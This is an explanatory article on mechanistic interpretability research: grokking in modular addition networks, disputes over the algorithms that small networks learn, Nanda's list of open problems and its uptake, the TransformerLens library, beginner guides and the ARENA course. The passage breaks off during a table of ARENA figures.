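Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for traces of it in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They defined two measures of progress. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss with only the five key frequencies available, so it falls as the general algorithm improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training questions with those frequencies removed. Memorised answers hardly depend on these five frequencies, so excluded loss rises as the network comes to rely on the general algorithm.

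Training then splits into three phases. Up to epoch 1,400 the network memorises. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400 the circuit forms, and excluded loss rises while restricted loss starts to fall, although accuracy on both sets of questions looks flat. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000 the network loses what it had memorised, and test accuracy jumps only in this phase.

The sudden change is therefore the end of a gradual one, which rules out an earlier suggestion that the network wanders at random until it finds a solution by chance. The cause seems to be weight decay, a part of the training procedure that constantly shrinks all weights. Memorising 3,800 answers takes larger weights than one general algorithm does, so weight decay slowly moves the network towards the algorithm. With a hundredth of the weight decay, grokking took 60 times as long, and without any such pressure it did not happen. The delay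 also depends on the amount of data. A network trained on 95 percent of the questions learns the general solution without a delay, since there is hardly any gap between the training questions and the rest.

Researchers can calculate these measures only after they know which frequencies the finished network uses, so they can use them to explain the jump in hindsight but not to predict when it will come.

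Later work supports the main claim. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied networks without attention that were trained on heavily corrupted answers and scored only 0.40 percent. An idealised network built from the angles in their weights scored 95.8 percent, so the weights already contained the right structure, but the networks could not yet use it.

It has been harder to explain why training finds sines and cosines. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved that frequencies compete within each neuron of a simple two-layer network. The frequency that starts out strongest and best aligned by chance wins, which would explain why different runs end up with different frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that this analysis assumes part of what it should explain by describing the weights in terms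 of frequencies from the start, and tries to derive the frequencies from the training data instead.

### Clocks and pizzas

The first serious challenge to step 2 came from Zhong and colleagues (2023). In *The Clock and the Pizza*, they argued that networks can use two algorithms, depending on their attention. In the *clock*, which they identified with Nanda's algorithm, attention multiplies the inputs, and the neurons receive the point on the circle that corresponds to a + b. In the *pizza*, attention is fixed and the network adds the points for a and b. The sum usually lies off the circle. Its direction depends on a + b, but its length depends on how far apart a and b are, which shouldn't matter for addition. Zhong and colleagues treated this dependence as the sign that a network was using the pizza algorithm.

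If similar networks trained on identical data could learn unrelated algorithms, that would count against universality, the third claim in *Zoom In*.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the supposed clock and the supposed pizza, the inputs to the neurons formed the same filled disc, and two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variation. Both networks also responded most strongly when a and b were close together. The researchers concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice. An earlier study by some of them, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), had also found that both kinds of network follow one scheme. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of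 roughly evenly spaced candidates, and combining the frequencies leaves only one.

Zhong and colleagues were right that networks can simply add the two points, but they seem to have been wrong that there is a second, separate algorithm. Nanda's account of the frequencies and final scores has held up, but his account of where the multiplication happens needed correcting. Attention appears to do less of it than people thought, and the neurons more.

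He and colleagues worked out how neurons manage this. In a version that is easier to analyse, each neuron adds cos(wa + φ) and cos(wb + φ), where φ is an offset of its own, and squares the result. The square contains the useful term cos(w(a+b) + 2φ) along with several useless ones. In the trained networks, the neuron's output weight for answer c follows cos(wc + 2φ), with exactly twice the offset, and the offsets of different neurons are spread evenly around the circle. When the network adds up many such neurons, most of the useless terms cancel, and the score for c is proportional to

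cos(w(a+b−c)) + ½cos(w(2a−c)) + ½cos(w(2b−c))

The first term is Nanda's score. The other two are errors that favour the answers 2a and 2b, but half as strongly as the first term favours the right answer, so with enough frequencies the network still picks the right answer. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among unreliable neurons.

### From adding numbers to shuffling cards

Bilal Chughtai wrote the code and ran all the experiments for the second sequel at MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with established researchers. Nanda supervised him, and the central idea came from Sam Marks in a conversation at a party.

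Addition modulo 113 is a *group*, a set with a rule for combining any two members into a third, in which every combination can be undone. The 120 ways to shuffle five cards also form a group, called S₅. Combining two shuffles means doing one after the other, and unlike in addition, the order matters. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine members of seven groups and asked whether the networks all used the same method.

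Mathematicians often study groups through *representations*, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each member a so that multiplying matrices matches combining members: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks look up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiply them, and score each answer c by

trace( ρ(ab) ρ(c⁻¹) )

where c⁻¹ undoes c and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when c = ab. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace equals 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so Nanda's algorithm is a special case.

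The evidence was much like Nanda's. In a network trained on S₅, scores from two representations accounted for 84.8 percent of the variation in the output, and the loss fell by 70 percent when the researchers discarded the rest. But across 50 runs on S₅, the networks learned different representations, and different numbers of them. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that universality holds only in a weak form. Networks learn solutions from a common family, but which ones a given network learns is partly chance.

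Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup for S₅ and for shuffles of six cards, and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons whose activity depends on where particular cards go, but no lookup tables of matrices and no matrix multiplication, except for one very simple representation that records whether a shuffle amounts to an odd or even number of swaps.

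Suppose a neuron helps to check whether two shuffles together move the card in position 5 to position 1. The first shuffle moves that card to some position i, and the second moves the card in some position j to position 1. Together they move the card from position 5 to position 1 exactly when i = j. The neuron receives 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 from one shuffle, depending on j, and −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 from the other, depending on i. These cancel only when i and j match. Because the neuron also outputs zero for negative totals, a second neuron with the signs reversed is needed to catch the remaining mismatches. For five cards there are 25 pairs of starting and ending positions, and together they identify every shuffle. Sets like "all shuffles that move card 5 to position 1" are called *cosets*, hence the paper's title.

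Stander and colleagues tested some of this explanation's odd predictions on 128 networks. Reversing the signs from one shuffle should ruin the cancellation, and accuracy fell to zero. Reversing the signs from both should change nothing, and accuracy stayed at 100 percent. Making neurons output the size of the total regardless of its sign should let each do the work of two, and the loss fell. Nothing in the matrix account would lead us to expect that drop in loss. Most of the original evidence, however, fits both explanations. For instance, the networks' outputs correlate with the traces, but counting shared cosets gives similar numbers.

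In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found both accounts incomplete. Each neuron does belong to a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had reported, but the matrices act by rearranging a small set of vectors. In the most common case for S₅ there are five vectors, one for each card, and each neuron compares a pair of them. Stander and colleagues were therefore largely right about the mechanism, since the neurons compare and cancel rather than multiply matrices. The finding also explains why representations kept appearing in the data.

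Wu and colleagues tested their explanation more strictly than earlier teams had. They turned it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. A good explanation should give a program that runs faster than brute force and still guarantees high accuracy. For S₅, theirs ran three times as fast as brute force and guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks. They couldn't get any useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone. But more than half of the networks did not get the 95 percent guarantee, so even this problem isn't fully solved.

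### What a beginner gets from a small model

Nanda advertised the project as a way into the field. In his post, he recommended starting by training a transformer on modular subtraction, working out what the corresponding algorithm should be, and trying to repeat his analysis. A free online notebook was enough, and training a network of this size takes minutes. He also listed open questions and invited readers to get in touch, and he later gave algorithmic problems their own category in his list of 200 open problems.

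A beginner can check whether an answer is right, because every input has a correct output and testing them all takes seconds. In the IOI study, the researchers had to invent sentences and could never try them all. Training runs also take little compute, which makes it practical to investigate odd results. One research group had linked grokking to sudden spikes in the loss during training. Nanda traced the spikes in his own runs to rounding errors, fixed the code, and saw grokking without them.

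Known answers also help experienced researchers. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) tested a new method for finding features on a network that had learned modular addition, because the features the method should find were already known.

The project also drew people into the field. Reviewing his post later, Nanda wrote that at least one participant he later mentored at MATS had told him they entered the field because of it. He thought the paper's popularity on Twitter had done more to attract people than its acceptance at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. He also counted more than 100 citations in under a year, though many of the citing papers mentioned it only as proof that the field existed.

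It's much less clear what we can learn about large models from such work. The techniques Nanda used to read the weights were specific to sines and cosines. Grokking needs just the right amount of data, repeated thousands of times, whereas large language models of the time were rarely trained on the same text twice. In what he labelled as speculation, Nanda suggested that their abilities might still arise through many small jumps, one for each circuit, which blend into a smooth curve.

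In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), he was asked whether findings from small models carry over, and said there wasn't much data. His main example was the induction head, which his former team had found in a two-layer model and then in every transformer it examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. That is decent evidence for studying small language models, but not much evidence that findings carry over from networks trained on arithmetic, which have one clean task and far more neurons than they need for it.

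The dispute over S₅ also shows that an explanation can pass several sensible checks and still get the mechanism wrong. The first explanation did so even though the three teams studied nearly the same tiny network, with every input available and a century of mathematics to draw on. Stander and colleagues expected real models to be even harder to interpret.

Nanda came to think that people overrated his result. In his later review he wrote that they underestimate how much harder even a one-layer language model is to interpret, and he called purely algorithmic work "largely played out". By then he was steering himself and the people he supervised towards research on real language models.

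## The list of 200 open problems, and what became of it

Nanda had closed his post on modular addition with a few open questions for readers. In late December 2022 he began publishing a list for the whole field, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. It is a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, with an introduction and one post for each of nine areas. He wrote it mainly for people new to the field who wanted to know where to start.

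Nanda argued that so few people had worked on these questions that plenty of easy ones were left. Beginners could already get small pretrained models and free online notebooks, and the list supplied the questions they still needed. He picked problems he expected newcomers to make quick progress on, and he warned that this left out important directions that were harder to turn into concrete tasks.

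### Nine areas and four grades

Each post starts by explaining why the area matters and which of its problems Nanda found most exciting. He hoped that someone who read only these opening sections would still come away with an overview of the field. Tips and reading material follow, and then the problems, with his favourites starred. He graded every problem by difficulty:

| Grade | Meaning | Estimated time | Problems |
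| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | A good first problem | A few days to two weeks, after learning the basics | 64 |
| B | Possible for a beginner, but a substantial project | Several weeks or more | 169 |
| C | Harder or vaguer, not for a first project | Two to three months for an intern | 91 |
| D | An ambitious idea that still needs planning | None given | 15 |

Nanda called the grades and times rough guesses. The counts come from a later copy of the list in Coda, an online document tool. That copy, titled *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, has 339 rows rather than 200, partly because some follow-up questions have their own rows. It also records a single grade where Nanda had given a range such as B–C. More than two thirds of the problems are graded A or B, so the list leans towards beginners.

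The easy problems are spread unevenly over the nine areas:

| Area | Problems | Grade A | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toy language models | 23 | 3 | What can a three-layer model do that a two-layer model can't? |
| Circuits in real language models | 38 | 5 | How does GPT-2 form a three-letter acronym? |
| Algorithmic problems | 33 | 9 | How does a small transformer sort a list? |
| Superposition | 45 | 6 | Does information about word position get dimensions of its own? |
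| Training dynamics | 38 | 6 | Do the heads in the IOI circuit form suddenly? |
| Techniques and tools | 59 | 10 | When does activation patching mislead? |
| Image models | 18 | 0 | Can a handmade curve detector include colour? |
| Reinforcement learning | 22 | 0 | How does a model trained to play Pong work? |
| Features in language models | 63 | 25 | Which neurons respond to Python code? |

The last area has the most easy problems because many of them need hardly any programming. Nanda had built a website, Neuroscope, that shows the texts on which each neuron in several language models fires most strongly. A beginner could browse it, guess what a neuron responds to, and type in new sentences to test the guess.

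### What makes a problem easy to start

One of the grade A problems reads, in full, "Taking the minimum or maximum of two ints" (whole numbers). A model for this task is as easy to train and check as one for modular addition. The reader can also work out beforehand how a transformer might compare two numbers, which gives them something specific to look for in the weights.

Another problem builds on the IOI study from Redwood Research. Researchers at Stanford had trained five copies of GPT-2 small from different random starting points, and Nanda asked of these models, "Does the same circuit arise?" He noted that Redwood's code should run on them almost unchanged. Either answer would be evidence about universality, the claim that different networks learn the same circuits. Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the IOI study, suggested many of the problems in this group.

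A grade B problem asks how a model picks the right pronoun after a phrase like "Lina is a great friend, isn't". It has all the properties that Nanda told beginners to look for:

- The answer is one token, so the researcher needs to explain only one prediction.
- There are two natural candidates, "she" and "he", so the difference between their logits measures success.
- The pattern is common in ordinary text, so the model has had good reason to learn it.
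- A person can imagine a simple procedure that solves it.

These are more or less the reasons IOI had worked so well. Nanda conceded that tasks chosen this way are an unrepresentative sample of what language models do. He wanted people to learn on easy tasks and then move on to others. Shlegeris had the same worry about REMIX but drew a more pessimistic conclusion.

By contrast, a grade D problem, "Explore Deep Double Descent", does not specify which model to use, what to measure or when to stop. Double descent is the odd finding that a network's errors on new data can fall, rise and fall again as the network grows.

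Nanda also supplied twelve toy language models to work on, which he had trained and released through TransformerLens, his software library for looking inside transformers. The models have between one and four layers. At each depth, one model has only attention heads and two also have MLP layers. One of those two uses GELU, a standard activation function, and the other uses SoLU, which Anthropic had designed to make neurons easier to interpret. All twelve started training with the same settings for their random weights and saw the data in the same order, so people could compare them fairly. Outsiders could now look for induction heads in the kind of model where Elhage and colleagues had found them.

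His tips are mostly about avoiding wasted effort. He recommended starting with the smallest model that shows the behaviour. A free notebook could hold a model with roughly 1.5 billion parameters, and he advised against anything much larger for a first project because the engineering would take too much time. Before examining the model's internals, people should give it many variations of the input and try to confuse it. Later they should keep asking whether a boring explanation would fit their results, because he thought inventing a complicated explanation for something simple was one of the biggest beginner mistakes.

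A list can't replace a supervisor. Nanda wrote that good research is hard to learn without mentorship, that a PhD takes several years to teach it, and that he had little time to mentor people himself. He suggested asking PhD students and other junior researchers for help, and told readers to count a failed project as a success if they had learned from it. That is sensible advice for a beginner, but it means that a count of published results will understate what the list achieved.

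For the field, he had a more ambitious target. He counted perhaps three well-understood circuits in language models and wanted at least twenty.

### The weekend version

Apart Research, an organisation that runs weekend research competitions in AI safety, held a hackathon on mechanistic interpretability in January 2023. Nanda condensed his advice for the participants in *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*. He advised them to watch his one-hour video on transformers, skim a demonstration of TransformerLens, copy it into a free notebook and pick a problem from the list. They could go back to the tutorials if they got stuck. He thought they should be able to make some progress on any grade A problem and perhaps on a grade B one.

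In the guide, Nanda said that algorithmic problems were the most likely to end in a complete explanation within a weekend. He wrote that participants working on toy language models shouldn't "expect to really finish anything". The tiny networks that people use to study superposition needed the least background, but he warned that it was easy to find something in them that looked exciting and had nothing to do with real models.

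Apart ran another interpretability hackathon in July 2023. One participant added their hackathon project to the Coda version of the list and called the work "rushed and crude", but hoped to polish it later. Most weekend projects were probably like that, but a hackathon gives people teammates and a deadline, which a list of problems on a forum doesn't.

Nanda also promoted the list in a talk published as *Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, telling the audience that the talk was "in part an ad" for the sequence.

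### Which problems people took up

Jay Bailey, a reader of the sequence, wanted a single document that he could sort by difficulty, so he made one in March 2023. His *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* has a row for each problem, with one column for existing work and another where people can list what they are working on. Anyone could propose an entry in a comment for Bailey to approve.

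The first 98 problems in the sheet cover the first three areas and the beginning of the fourth. Twenty of them have an entry for existing work. In the following breakdown, "grade A" leaves out problems for which Nanda gave a range, such as A–B:

| Area | Grade A with existing work | Others with existing work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toy language models | (none graded A) | 0 of 23 |
| Circuits in real language models | 2 of 3 | 4 of 35 |
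| Algorithmic problems | 6 of 9 | 6 of 24 |
| Superposition (first four problems) | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Total | 9 of 13 | 11 of 85 |

Two of the nine grade A entries are doubtful. In one row, links about finding the largest number in a list have replaced the original problem, which was about modular addition. In another, the sheet links to code that the Coda version lists as work in progress. Even without these two, people had reported work on more than half of the grade A problems, compared with about one in eight of the rest.

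Difficulty doesn't fully explain which problems have an entry. Excluding the grade A problems, a quarter of the algorithmic ones have an entry, compared with about a ninth of those on real language models and none of those on toy language models. Nanda had trained twelve models especially for the toy language model problems, but nobody reported finishing anything with them. Much as his hackathon guide had predicted, beginners finished the tractable problems. These were mostly the algorithmic ones, which the list's introduction had described as cleaner but less useful.

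Most of the results were small. Only five of the twenty entries link to a research paper, none of them for a grade A problem. The grade A entries link to notebooks, code, shared documents and a forum post. One appears to be a final project for a course at Yale. The code for sorting fixed-length lists is named after its finding, "one attention head is all you need".

Many people also signed up for a problem and left no result. Eight of the 98 rows have a name in the second column but no existing work. In the Coda version, one volunteer signed up for five superposition problems within three weeks in the spring of 2023, and the only finished work on any of the five is by somebody else. He may well have learned a lot from them, but we can't tell from the records.

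The best record for the later areas is *Card View for COP*, a page of the Coda document that marks problems with existing work. It marks three of the next 156 problems, which run to the end of the image models. This is certainly an undercount, because it marks only nine of the first 98, where Bailey's sheet has twenty. Even if the real number is two or three times as high, people took up far fewer of the later problems. Perhaps many readers never got that far. About a year after publication, the introduction had 104 points on LessWrong, and the posts on the first eight areas had between 13 and 39 each.

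All three marked problems are grade A, and each is to write a program that finds a known type of attention head: previous token heads, duplicate token heads or induction heads. TransformerLens now has a function that detects exactly these three types, the kind of useful contribution that is easy to miss in a count of papers.

People reported their own work or other work they happened to know about, so the records have large gaps. One grade B problem is to find out whether GPT-3 could identify what the texts that activate a neuron have in common. In May 2023 OpenAI published GPT-4's explanations of every neuron in GPT-2 XL, which has over 300,000, but the card view still shows no work on the problem. Another problem is to explain why networks that learn modular addition settle on particular frequencies. He and colleagues have since explained much of this, but the page doesn't list that work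 either.

The sheet also includes work that had little to do with Nanda's list. Its entry on how models recall facts is a 2023 paper by Mor Geva and colleagues, and Geva had been studying the insides of language models for years before Nanda wrote the list. One entry links to a forum post that discusses the problem only in general terms, and another links to a paper that "may tackle" its problem. The sheet is therefore a poor record of research, but it is better evidence of what beginners chose to do and how far they got.

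### From exercise to paper

The best-documented case is a grade B problem about sequences. After "1 2 3 4", GPT-2 predicts "5", and after "Monday" and "Tuesday" it predicts "Wednesday". An induction head can't do this by itself, because the right answer may not have occurred earlier in the text.

Bailey's sheet links to a 2023 forum post about how GPT-2 small handles time, which described heads that output the next member of a sequence. Rhys Gould, Euan Ong, George Ogden and Arthur Conmy continued this work in a December 2023 paper and named such heads *successor heads*. A successor head attends to a token that belongs to a natural order, such as "Monday", and raises the score of the token that follows it in that order. The same head can do this for numbers, days and months. Gould and colleagues found successor heads in several families of language models, with between 31 million and 12 billion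 parameters. The heads seem to rely on ten features, one for each remainder after division by ten, so that the model represents 3, 13 and 23 partly in the same way.

The entry also lists the "rushed and crude" weekend project from the July hackathon. Its author had found that a single head, number 1 in layer 9, helped with several kinds of sequence. The sheet credits the paper to the forum post and lists the hackathon work separately, so at least two groups investigated the question within a year of the list's publication. The sheet doesn't show whether Gould and colleagues got the idea from Nanda or had it independently.

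The pronoun problem has a clearer connection to the list. Chris Mathwin and his teammates worked on it at a hackathon, using sentences of the same form as the one about Lina, and reported a preliminary circuit in GPT-2 small. Later in 2023, Conmy and other researchers used the task as one of the test cases for a program that searches for circuits automatically. This is a good outcome for a hackathon project, since others could use the task without accepting every detail of the circuit.

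Even the exercise about the larger of two numbers led to published research. Its row links to a notebook on finding the maximum of a list and to Jason Gross's attempt to formalise the explanation in Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In 2024 Gross and colleagues published a method for proving that a small transformer reaches a certain accuracy on this task. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, including Gross, then used the same approach to prove their accuracy guarantees for the card-shuffling networks. It helped here that the problem was trivial, because nobody could have written such a proof for GPT-2.

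A fourth case from the list is how a small transformer adds five-digit numbers. Nanda had noticed that such a model learns the task in several separate jumps, roughly one for each digit. In October 2023 Philip Quirke published an explanation, which the sheet lists under two problems. He and Fazl Barez turned it into a paper, which found that the model handles the digits in parallel and only later combines them with the carries.

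These four cases are among the best outcomes I could find in the sheet, and they are not typical. In each, somebody kept going after finishing the original exercise, and at least two involved Conmy, who had by then published a major circuit study. A list gives people a starting point, but they also need the motivation to continue and contact with someone who knows what would make a good paper.

### Out of date after nineteen months

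On 19 July 2024 Nanda added a note to the introduction saying that the sequence was fairly out of date. He no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems, though he hoped it would still be of historical interest. His main example of a missing topic was sparse autoencoders, which had become one of the areas he found most interesting. He hoped to write a second version one day.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. The list had treated superposition mainly as an obstacle to study in toy models, or to get around by looking for the few neurons with a single clear meaning. Many of these problems mattered less once researchers could try to extract the overlapping features directly. A similar note above the post on superposition, *200 COP in MI* (short for "concrete open problems"), advises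 readers to look at the work on sparse autoencoders first because it "substantially changes the landscape of what problems matter here".

The largest area of the list was probably the worst affected. Nearly all of its 63 problems concern individual neurons, and its 25 grade A problems had been the easiest starting point for people who could barely program. Other problems depended on particular models, including three about a language model that the research group CarperAI had announced but not yet released.

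The questions about algorithmic tasks and the IOI circuit did not depend on neurons in this way. Most of them were still open in 2024, but by then researchers, including Nanda, had become more interested in other problems.

Other people's lists went out of date just as quickly. In July 2024 Chris Olah published "The Next Five Hurdles" in Anthropic's monthly updates. He began by recalling which open problems he would have considered key to the field a year earlier.

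Newcomers kept using Nanda's list after he withdrew his recommendation. Bailey's spreadsheet doesn't warn that the problems are old, and five people signed up for a problem after the withdrawal. The last, in May 2025, chose a question about toy language models with three and four layers. Free material stays online and keeps appearing in searches, whether or not its author still recommends it. Someone who found the spreadsheet in 2025 could easily have spent a month on a question that few researchers still cared about.

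### The lists that followed

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation in London, also published a list of over 45 project ideas in July 2024. Its interpretability team had been deciding what to do next and had come up with more projects than it could take on. The team said that Nanda's list had been very useful to people entering the field but no longer reflected what researchers considered the frontier. Some of Apollo's ideas are worked out much more precisely than others. The team had seriously considered doing the projects itself, whereas Nanda had tried to imagine what a beginner could manage.

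The next major list, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), has the same title as the Coda document but is otherwise very different. It reviewed the state of the field in January 2025 and has 29 authors from companies, universities and nonprofits, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, MIT and Harvard. Apollo compiled their views on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder.

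Sharkey and colleagues sort the open problems into those about methods, those about applying the methods, and those about the field's relations with society, such as what interpretability could contribute to regulation. One of the central problems is how to divide a network into parts that a person can understand separately. That could occupy a research group for years, and the paper gives it no difficulty grade or time estimate. A funder could use the paper to decide what to support, and an established researcher could use it to see where the methods fall short, but a beginner looking for a problem to work on next week would get little from it.

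But questions this broad should stay relevant for longer. Nanda's problems were easy to start because they named a model, a behaviour and often a piece of code, and they went out of date when people lost interest in those models and behaviours. I doubt that anyone could write an equally concrete list that lasts a decade. Nanda could at least write and publish his list alone within weeks, while the review appeared in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* only in September 2025, eight months after its first release.

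Conmy and Nanda wrote the review with others, including people who had been junior or new to the field when the list came out and were now helping to set its agenda. Bilal Chughtai, the second author, had published his first study in the area two years earlier, under Nanda's supervision at MATS. Stefan Heimersheim had drafted a guide to toy language models that Nanda recommended to hackathon participants. In early 2023, Joseph Bloom had studied decision transformers, which learn to choose actions from recorded examples. The card view of Nanda's list marks that problem as having existing work, which is probably Bloom's. Most of those who had been junior or new had also had mentors, so the list doesn't deserve much of the credit for their progress.

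Beginners now have more guidance on what to read. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) arranges the research by task, so a newcomer can start from a question and find the techniques used to answer it. It still builds on features, circuits and universality, the three ideas from *Zoom In*. The field's basic concepts have evidently lasted much better than its lists of problems. But because a survey describes existing work, it can't show a reader which small project would be good to try this month.

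Nanda still writes down such projects, but now mainly for people applying to work with him at MATS, who have to attempt one as part of their application. The projects are small enough for an applicant to make progress in days, and he can replace them for each new round. He also looks at the applicants' work, which he could never do for everyone who tried a problem from the public list.

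## Free software, guides and the ARENA course

A newcomer who picked a problem from Nanda's list also needed a way to look inside a model. When Nanda tried independent research after leaving Anthropic in 2022, he found good free software for running and training language models, but very little for studying their internals. He wrote his own and released it that year, first as EasyTransformer and then as TransformerLens. Its main features follow those of Garcon, the tool that Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah had built for Anthropic's staff.

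### From a prompt to an edited activation

A session with TransformerLens usually has four steps:

1. *Load a model.* One line of code downloads an open model such as GPT-2 small, weights included.
2. *Run a prompt.* The model returns its logits for the next token.
3. *Store the activations.* The command `run_with_cache` returns the logits together with the activations inside the model, each under its own name. The user can then look up where a particular attention head attended, or what the residual stream contained after the sixth layer.
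4. *Change one of them.* The user writes a short function and attaches it to a named place in the model, called a *hook*. On the next run, the model hands the activation at that place to the function and carries on with whatever comes back. The function might set the activation to zero or, for activation patching, swap in one from a different prompt.

Most of a beginner's work is deciding which of a model's internal numbers to look at, and even a small model produces many. GPT-2 small splits "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" into ten tokens and represents each as a vector of 768 numbers, so the residual stream at a single layer contains 7,680 numbers.

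### A first exercise

In his guide of September 2025, Nanda suggests building a *steering vector* for happiness. This is a list of numbers that pushes a model towards happier text when the user adds it to the residual stream. The beginner asks a chatbot to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them all through GPT-2 small, and stores the residual stream at a middle layer. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages:

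v = (average over happy prompts) − (average over sad prompts)

An example with invented numbers shows why this might work. Suppose the vectors had three entries instead of 768, and there were only two prompts of each kind:

| Prompt | Activation |
| --- | --- |
| Happy, about a wedding | (3, 1, 5) |
| Happy, about a football match | (5, 1, −1) |
| *Happy average* | (4, 1, 2) |
| Sad, about a funeral | (1, 1, 4) |
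| Sad, about a lost dog | (−1, 1, 0) |
| *Sad average* | (0, 1, 2) |
| *Difference* | (4, 0, 0) |

The second entry is the same for every prompt, so it cancels in the subtraction. The third varies a lot with the subject of the prompt, but its average is the same for happy and sad prompts, so it cancels too. Only the first entry, which differs between happy and sad prompts, is left.

The beginner then attaches a hook that replaces each activation x at that layer with x + αv, where α sets the strength, and has the model continue some ordinary sentences. A second language model rates how happy the continuations sound, and the ratings go up if the exercise has worked.

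With real prompts, the other entries never cancel perfectly. If half of the happy prompts mention birthdays and none of the sad ones do, the vector will partly represent birthdays. A careful beginner would read the output as well as the ratings, and compare the results with those from a random vector of the same length. Even a clear success shows only that this direction can make the text happier, not that GPT-2 uses it when writing happy text on its own.

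The exercise needs no training run and can be done in an afternoon. It covers most of what a first project requires, including a measurement that could contradict the hypothesis.

### Who keeps the library running

Nanda stopped maintaining TransformerLens fairly early. Joseph Bloom, who had used it for his work on decision transformers, took over and in spring 2024 asked Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, to replace him. Meyer wrote in *TransformerLens 2.0* that he had no research background. In his first month he dealt with all the outstanding code contributions, about 30 from around 20 people.

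Users complained most often that the library didn't support the model they wanted to study. The big advantage of Nanda's design was that every model ran on the same library code, so an experiment written for one would work on the others. But somebody had to rewrite each new type of model to fit, and mistakes in the rewriting could make it behave differently from the original. Version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families.

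Larson (2026) announced a different approach in *TransformerLens 3.0*, where the library now leaves the original model as it is and adds a layer of uniform names on top. This lets it load about 9,000 models. Jonah Larson, also a software engineer, became the main maintainer in February 2026 when Meyer needed to step back.

This work has cost little. The 2025 Manifund appeal *TransformerLens Bridge Funding* asked for $10,000 to pay Meyer for two months and $3,000 for a junior contributor. Nanda funded Meyer's two months. A supporter commenting on the appeal counted more than 500 public code repositories that depended on the library, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and METR.

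The main alternative is nnsight, which has always worked with the original model, and with any network written in PyTorch. Its users write their changes as ordinary code, in the order the model computes, without attaching hooks. They also have to know what each model's parts are called, since GPT-2's layers, for instance, are under `transformer.h` and those of Meta's Llama are under `model.layers`. nnsight can send the same experiment to NDIF, a shared computing service that hosts models too large for the user's own machine. Without that option, many outsiders had been limited to small models.

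TransformerLens is still downloaded more than nnsight. DepScope's *transformer_lens* lists 19,775 weekly downloads in April 2026, and DepScope's *nnsight* lists 6,807 in March. But nnsight has grown quickly. Eight months after its first release, it had only 2,970 downloads in a whole month, according to Ecosyste.ms' *nnsight*.

### Nanda's two guides

At the end of 2022 Nanda published a guide to getting started in mechanistic interpretability, along with a long glossary. He apologised for linking mostly to his own material, but hardly anyone else was writing for beginners. His later revision of the guide relied heavily on exercises by Callum McDougall, who went on to found ARENA.

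The guide set a stopping point for each step. Learners could move on from general machine learning once they had trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, and from TransformerLens once they had worked through McDougall's tutorial and understood 80 percent of the solutions. Nanda wanted people to spend at least a third of their time writing code. After the basics, they could replicate a paper, work on a problem from his list or read around the field.

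His September 2025 guide is much stricter about time and recommends spending at most a month on the basics. These include building a small transformer and learning four techniques well enough to code them: activation patching, linear probes (simple classifiers that test whether a model's activations contain particular information), sparse autoencoders, and finding the texts that activate a feature most strongly. A learner needs to know how to use a sparse autoencoder but not how to train one.

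Nanda recommends that learners next spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, without worrying about choosing good ones. He advises them to drop an approach that has taught them nothing in two hours, and to spend at least an hour after each project working out what went wrong. He suggests starting longer research only after this stage, in sprints of one or two weeks, and switching to something else after each sprint unless the project looks really promising.

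Reading around the field was one of the three main routes in 2022, but by 2025 it had become a mistake to avoid. Nanda had seen people with an academic background spend months reading papers before running a single experiment. The throwaway projects resemble the older guide's suggestion to try five problems for a day or two each. That was one option among several then, but by 2025 it was the normal way to learn.

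Both guides are based on the belief that mechanistic interpretability is unusually easy to learn alone. Nanda still advised everyone to look for a mentor. He wrote that when he began supervising people, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made.

### ARENA

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) gives participants more supervision than a written guide does, but less than a mentor would. They attend a lecture in the morning and work through McDougall's exercises in pairs, with teaching assistants in the room. The course drew on material from Redwood's MLAB and on Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum. Since its third run, it has taken place at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office it shares with research groups and other training programmes.

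O'Rourke and McDougall described the second run, in 2023, and ARENA has published an impact report on every run since the fourth. The figures come from the organisers' own surveys of participants:

| Run | Applications | Participants | Length | Time on interpretability | Enjoyment (out of 10) | Full-time safety positions confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.0, May–June 2023 | not given | 16 surveyed | 6 weeks | 8 days | not given | 1, soon afterwards |
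| 3.0, early 2024 | not given | 11 | 4 weeks | not given | not given | not given |
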